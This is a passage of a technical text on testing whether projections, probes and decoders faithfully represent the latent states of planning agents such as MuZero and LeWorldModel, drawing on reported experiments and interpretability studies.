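| PushT, chosen directions | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| PushT, random directions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Cube, chosen directions | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Cube, random directions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.96 |

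These scores are for the environment's state, not a value function, but one can run the same test on V. The scores suggest that a two-dimensional picture of PushT would be almost useless for reading positions, even with well-chosen axes. For Cube, two directions predict the cube's horizontal coordinates with R² of 0.92 and 0.95 but do not predict its height at all, a failure that the average hides. The score for height is still 0.00 with 32 directions and rises to 0.95 only with 128.

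A high R² for V can hide rare errors in the same way. Suppose the values in MountainCar have a standard deviation of 30 steps and the picture has an R² of 0.96. The mean squared error is then 0.04 × 900 = 36, which could mean that every value is wrong by about 6 steps, or that 99 percent of the values are exact and the rest are wrong by 60 steps. Large, rare errors are plausible near the sharp drop in MountainCar's value function, so the researcher should also plot the errors and look at the largest ones.

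The score for value gives no information about the policy or the dynamics. To test the policy, one can measure how often the coordinates in the picture predict the agent's preferred action. To test the dynamics, one can predict the reward and the next point in the picture from the current point and the action. The accuracy of these two predictions measures how closely the picture satisfies the two equations of a homomorphism.

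### Measuring the distance off the plane

A high score on encoded states need not carry over to unrolled ones, which may differ from them in directions that the picture omits. For a PCA picture with axes W and centre z̄, the part of a latent state that the picture omits is

$$r(z)=(z-\bar z)-WW^\top(z-\bar z),$$

and its length is the distance from z to the displayed plane, or to the displayed three-dimensional space. One computes this distance for held-out encoded states and for states after one, two, three or more applications of g, and then compares the typical lengths.

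Suppose an agent with L = 4 has encoded states whose omitted component has a standard deviation of 0.05, while the omitted component of its unrolled states is 0.3. The unrolled states are then six standard deviations away from the displayed space, yet their dots could appear in the middle of the dots for the encoded states. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the two kinds of state coincide.

A short distance to the plane does not establish that the unrolled and encoded states coincide, because an unrolled state can lie exactly on the plane in a region that the encoder never uses. The distance to the nearest encoded state, measured in all L dimensions, detects this case. Neither distance measures the effect on the agent's predictions. For example, if the predicted value is V = 5·z₂, a deviation of 3 along z₁ does not change the value, while a deviation of 0.3 along z₂ changes it by 1.5.

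The choice of distance also matters. Some researchers use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. The latent states A = (0, 1, 0.2, 0.4) and B = (0, 1, 0.8, 0.4) have a cosine similarity of 0.90, which is close to 1, but their values in the earlier example are −60 and −90.

### How unrolled states degrade in trained agents

Guei and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of unrolled states in MuZero, comparing them with encoded states rather than with a plane. They trained one agent each for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each agent had a decoder trained jointly with its other networks to reconstruct observations from latent states. The Atari agents also had a consistency loss. All five agents unrolled g for five steps during training.

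The decoder did not clearly help or harm play. In 200 games against agents trained without a decoder, the Go agent trained with one was rated 89 Elo points higher and the Gomoku agent 49 points higher, a modest advantage. In Atari, the average return with the decoder fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout, rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pacman and hardly changed in Pong.

Guei and colleagues applied PCA to four trajectories from each game: the true observations, the observations decoded from encoded states, those decoded after five unrolled steps, and those decoded after unrolling from the start of the game. In Go and Gomoku, all four followed much the same path. In the Atari games, the five-step trajectory stayed close to the true one, but the trajectory unrolled from the start did not.

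These pictures show decoded observations, so agreement in them does not establish that the latent states agree. PCA can also hide errors in the decoded images. A decoded Atari frame has 96 × 96 × 3 values, and the ball in Breakout takes up very few of them, so the leading components could match even if the ball were missing.

Guei and colleagues also measured errors without a projection. In 500 games from the beginning of training and 500 from the end, they compared unrolled latent states with encoded ones by cosine similarity, and compared the values and policies that f computed from each. Errors generally grew with the number of unrolled steps, though in Breakout and Ms. Pacman they levelled off after about 100 steps. Errors were also larger on the early games, which were unfamiliar to the fully trained networks.

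The agents still played well, and Guei and colleagues attribute this to averaging in the search. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 successive unrolled values were much more accurate than single values, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Gomoku the error of the average levelled off at about 0.2, and in Pong averaging made little difference because the errors were consistently in one direction. Their theoretical argument for why planning tolerates the errors holds only if the average error shrinks towards zero. If g made every path through one action look 10 steps shorter than it is, averaging more paths would not remove the error.

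The effect of search size on playing strength fits this explanation. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already scored almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play worsened once the search reached thousands of simulations. A single unrolled state may therefore have an inaccurate value even when the search containing it chooses a good move, so good play doesn't show that the color of any one dot is accurate.

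### Running the planner on reduced states

The most direct test replaces each latent state with the version that the picture retains and runs the planner on it. For PCA, the replacement is

$$\tilde z=\bar z+WW^\top(z-\bar z),$$

which keeps the displayed coordinates and sets the others to their averages. If a picture shows only the first two coordinates and the averages of the other two are 0.5 and 0.4, both A and B become (0, 1, 0.5, 0.4). The value is then −70.5, which is wrong by 10.5 steps for A and 19.5 for B.

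The scope of the test depends on where the researcher substitutes z̃ for the original state. Giving z̃ only to f tests whether the displayed coordinates are enough to predict values and policies. Giving it only to g tests whether they are enough to predict rewards and successor states. Replacing every state in the search tree tests both, and lets errors accumulate as they would for a viewer who tried to follow the search in the picture. In each case, the researcher compares the values, the share of visits each root action receives, the chosen action and finally the return, with and without the replacement.

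Failure in this test may mean that the omitted coordinates matter or that z̃ is a vector the networks never produce. For example, replacing the last two coordinates of the latent state (0.3, 0, 1, 0.7) with the same averages gives (0.3, 0, 0.5, 0.4), which cannot occur in MuZero because it has no entry equal to 1. Rescaling it gives a possible state, (0.6, 0, 1, 0.8), but doubles the first coordinate, which the picture was supposed to preserve.

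One way to test a picture of the latent space is to replace each latent state with the recorded state whose dot is closest to its own. If the two dots nearly coincide but the planner's values or actions differ, the picture has merged states that the planner treats differently. This test also works for t-SNE and UMAP, which have no formula for turning a dot back into a latent state. It requires enough recorded states for every dot to have a close neighbor.

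Success in the test is hard to interpret from returns alone. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* found that, across eight tasks, MuZero agents trained with search but acting without it, by sampling moves directly from the policy, achieved a median of 90.3 percent of full MuZero's performance. Search at test time strongly improved performance only in the control task Acrobot and in 9×9 Go. In the other tasks, a replacement could ruin every imagined successor and still leave the return almost unchanged, as long as it preserved the policy at the root.

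Comparing values and root visits before looking at returns makes this more likely to be noticed. Another safeguard is to include a task in which search is known to matter. MountainCar is a poor choice because a very simple policy can solve it.

### Planning with distances in a subspace

Jang and Ryoo's planning experiments come close to such a replacement test, but they reduce only one part of the planner. LeWorldModel encodes an image of the goal and scores a plan by the distance between the goal's latent state and the plan's predicted final latent state, without using a value function. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the shortest distances, draws new sequences around those, and repeats.

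Jang and Ryoo left the encoder, the predictor and the search unchanged and measured the distance in a subspace of k dimensions. To choose the subspace, they fitted a matrix A that predicts the next latent state from the current one without using the action. If the latent states follow a standard Gaussian at every step and each is a linear function of the previous one plus Gaussian noise, the noise has covariance I − AAᵀ. They kept the k eigenvectors of this covariance with the least noise, and constrained A so that the same eigenvectors would work for predictions over any number of steps.

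The experiment compared planning in chosen subspaces with planning in random ones, using 2 to 192 dimensions on six tasks. On most tasks, planning with a small number of chosen dimensions worked about as well as planning with all 192, and random subspaces gave similar results but generally needed more dimensions. PushT, the exception, needed the full space.

In three navigation tasks, planning succeeded more often with the reduced distance than with the full one. With distant goals and ten-step plans, the success rate rose from 60.0 to 96.7 percent in TwoRoom, from 42.0 to 96.7 percent in a U-shaped maze, and by 15.3 percentage points in a larger maze. Random subspaces gave no comparable improvement. Jang and Ryoo chose k on one set of episodes and measured these rates on another, which reduces the risk that the gains come from a k that happened to suit the test episodes. But each rate comes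 from the same 50 starting points and goals.

They conclude that the latent state contains a great deal of information irrelevant to planning. The gains in the navigation tasks support this, since removing directions from the distance would be unlikely to help if all of them measured progress towards the goal. The results for random subspaces are weaker evidence, because random projection can roughly preserve relative distances regardless of what the directions represent. A random k-dimensional subspace of a 192-dimensional space keeps k/192 of a squared distance on average. With k = 32, the share kept typically varies by about 23 percent of that average, so the ranking of plans may survive well enough even if every direction matters. With k = 2, it varies by about 99 percent.

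Choosing axes at random does little to prevent distortion in a two- or three-dimensional picture. Even with more dimensions, a random projection may preserve a value function V less well than it preserves distances. Distance adds up contributions from all directions, so a random sample of directions can be used to estimate it, but V may depend on a single direction that the sample misses.

The experiments also do not show that the planner could work without the discarded directions, because the predictor received all 192 numbers at every imagined step. Only the final comparison with the goal used the reduced version. The equivalent test in MuZero would give reduced states to f and full states to g. A direction that seems irrelevant in that test could still determine which state the next action leads to.

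Choosing the subspace with PCA worked less well. Averaged over the six tasks, the success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with nearby goals and 13.1 points lower with distant ones. This would be expected if the latent states are close to a standard Gaussian, which gives PCA little basis for ranking directions. How well Jang and Ryoo's own choice works also depends on how the model was trained. For a version of the TwoRoom model without a regularizer, their projection left the success rate at 52 percent.

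### Readings that fail on unfamiliar states

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a reduced model can pass every test on familiar data and fail on new data. They trained small language models, two-layer Transformers, on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one. To find that opening bracket, the network compares vectors called keys and queries. Researchers often project such vectors onto their leading singular vectors, a method closely related to PCA, and use the resulting picture to explain the network.

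Friedman and colleagues put the projected vectors back into the network. When they kept only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures that had appeared in training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The same happened when they replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75 percent of the time. At depths 11 and 12, a version with eight dimensions failed in some cases that the original got right.

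They repeated the test with four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions were less faithful to the originals on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component that copies such names reduced agreement with the original network to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on the other languages. But deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap, so testing on unfamiliar data does not always reveal a bad simplification.

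Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations, and both apply to a projected latent space. The axes are fitted to a particular sample, so they can omit a direction that varies only outside it. They can also omit a direction that varies within the sample, but too little to be among the leading ones. Fitting the axes to more varied data helps with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

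This could also happen in a planner. Suppose one latent coordinate is 0.5 in every encoded state, so PCA discards it without loss. The picture then passes the value prediction and replacement tests perfectly on encoded states. But if g changes the coordinate to 0.8 after several steps, and V falls by 100 for each unit of it, the picture overestimates the value of the unrolled state by 30. A planner generates unrolled states at every move, so the unfamiliar data that can expose a bad reading are part of its normal operation. Friedman and colleagues experimented on language models, so how often this happens in planning agents remains to be measured.

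Simplification can also improve performance. When Friedman and colleagues restricted their network's attention to the single best match, it did slightly better than the original on deep nesting. Jang and Ryoo's reduced distance improved navigation. Neither improvement makes the simplified version a more accurate description of the original, because a faithful replacement would also reproduce the original's mistakes. A test of a reading should therefore measure agreement with the full planner and count a higher return as a disagreement.

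### Testing with actions the agent rarely takes

Unusual action sequences are an obvious source of unfamiliar states for a planning agent. He et al. tested how well MuZero's model predicts the rewards of such sequences. Starting from situations in the agent's own play, they ran every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout, both in the model and in the real environment. They then ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error in predicted return was larger for less likely sequences, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training.

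They also tested whether a model saved at one point in training could evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps of play are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

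Values from f have a similar weakness. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* reports a test with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the probability the policy assigns it. The puzzle game Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and choose the one with the highest value. This did substantially worse than following the policy alone, even with the real simulator in place of g. The simulator gives exact successors, so the errors must have come from the values.

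These experiments indicate which states a test should include, but they don't measure what a projection loses, because they compare the model with the environment. If all the held-out states come from ordinary play, a good score doesn't show that the picture is accurate for branches of the search tree that the agent rarely explores. One can score the picture separately on encoded states, on states from likely action sequences and on states from unlikely ones. Comparing the model's predicted rewards with the environment's rewards on the same sequences then separates errors in the picture from errors in the model.

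### Information that can be recovered but is not used

To test whether the latent state contains particular information, such as the car's velocity, researchers often train a simple function, called a probe, to predict it from that state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that limiting probes to simple functions avoids trivial results, since a sufficiently powerful function could compute almost anything from the input information that the latent state retains. A probe can use all L dimensions, so it can find information that a projection hides.

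But a probe can recover information that the planner doesn't use. In the example with V = 5·z₂, a probe recovers z₁ perfectly, although changing z₁ has no effect on the value. A probe can also fail when the information is present. Relabelling the latent space by cubing each coordinate can make a linear probe less accurate without changing the agent's behavior.

In practice, the result can depend on the kind of probe. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks, both trained on 50,000 latent states per environment. In the Two-Room environment, adding a training target for the model made the linear probes less accurate and the neural ones more accurate. Someone using only linear probes would have concluded that the model had lost information about position.

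Decoders have the same limits. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the planner, so the decoder's loss favored latent states that kept information about the image, whether or not the search needed it. When they varied the weights of the decoder and consistency losses in Breakout, the decoded images ranged from mostly wrong to much clearer, but the average return stayed between 331 and 384, with no clear trend. Decoding quality is therefore a poor guide to how well the agent plans with its latent states.

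Even the best Breakout decoder failed to show the ball. The agent could hardly have averaged 359 points without any information about where the ball was, so the latent state probably contained information that the decoder could not render. Training the decoder after the agent, with the agent's weights frozen, would at least avoid changing the latent states that the decoder is meant to explain.

A state that decodes to a blurry image can still be useful. Guei and colleagues decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree and found clear boards for legal positions and blurry ones for impossible positions, such as those after the end of the game. Yet the values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end, which helps explain why such nodes do little harm to the search.

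Several studies from 2026 compare probe scores with planning success. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained variants of LeWorldModel on PushT with additional losses that required the latent states to predict actions. The R² of linear probes for the state and for actions differed by at most 0.03 between the variants, but planning success ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 percent. The information was equally available in all the variants, but they differed in whether distance in the latent space, which the planner uses as its cost, ranked plans correctly.

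Wang and colleagues tested how well latent distance ranks action sequences by scoring 64 sequences for each of 30 pairs of start and goal, once by latent distance and once by running them in the simulator. The average rank correlation between the two scores was 0.28 for the original model and 0.41 to 0.42 for the variants with action losses. This correlation does not fully explain planning success, because a variant with a correlation of 0.42 succeeded 64.0 percent of the time and one with 0.41 succeeded 92.7 percent. For MuZero, one can compute the same correlation between the returns the model predicts for a set of action sequences and the returns they actually earn.

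*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested whether a model correctly predicts how actions change a probed quantity. The main test used Cheetah, a simulated running body, and three trained copies of LeWorldModel. A probe first had to recover the body's speed from encoded states, which it did with an R² of about 0.6. It also had to detect how changes in the actions affected speed five steps later in the real environment, which it did with an R² of only 0.13 to 0.20. The model then predicted the same five steps. The effects that the probe measured in these predicted states were less accurate than predicting no effect.

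The imagined change in the full latent state had a similar direction to the real change, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part that the probe uses to estimate speed was nearly unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A plot dominated by the rest of the change would show the real and imagined steps as almost parallel arrows and hide the error in speed.

This severe failure occurred in none of five copies of another model, PreJEPA, and in only one of three copies of LeWorldModel on a task in which a finger spins an object. All of these models still predicted effects less accurately than the probe could read them from real outcomes. The probe was also trained on encoded states. If a model represents unrolled states differently, as MuZero does, the probe may misread them even though the model's own networks read them correctly. Training a second probe on unrolled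 states would help distinguish a wrong prediction from a correct one represented differently.

Vakalis also examined five sizes of TD-MPC2, which is closer to MuZero. On Cheetah, the models that predicted the body's future state less accurately tended to earn lower returns (rank correlation −0.90), while their reward errors were small and nearly the same. The largest model had almost the best reward predictions, the worst predictions of the body's state and a very low return. Five related models on one task cannot establish a general rule, but they show that a model can predict rewards accurately and still predict the dynamics poorly.

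### Changing the latent state to test a reading

Testing whether a planner uses some information requires changing that information and observing the effect. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that remove information from a representation from methods that replace it with other information. It also notes that an edit must be selective. If the edit damages unrelated parts of the state, one cannot tell which part caused a change in the output.

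*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) applied this idea to networks that predict moves for a cube puzzle. The researchers trained linear probes to read the color of each square, then used the probes to overwrite the network's representation of one cube position with that of another. They counted how often the network's preferred move was good for the new position instead of the old one. This happened more often in networks whose training had included an explicit model of the cube, which suggests these networks relied more on their representation of the position. The same procedure would work on a planner, although these networks do not search in a latent space.

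In MountainCar, one could take the latent state of a car at x = 0.3 moving right at 0.05 and shift it until the velocity probe reads −0.05 and the position probe still reads 0.3. If the agent uses the direction the probe found, the value should drop by dozens of steps from about −5, and the preferred action should change from right to left, because the car must now go back through the valley. If the probe's reading changes but the value and the action do not, the probe has found information that f does not use there. Running g on the edited state then tests whether the next position moves left. As with reduced states, the result is easier to interpret if the edited vector stays close to one the encoder produces for that situation.

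Researchers disagree about how much such edits prove when an algorithm searches for the subspace to change. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that these methods can produce "interpretability illusions". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) answers that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions they found in practice resulted from how they had trained and evaluated the method. Testing axes already fixed by PCA removes one source of false positives, because the researcher does not search for a subspace that produces the desired effect. When a subspace is found by search, testing the edit on new episodes and on unrolled states makes a chance success less likely.
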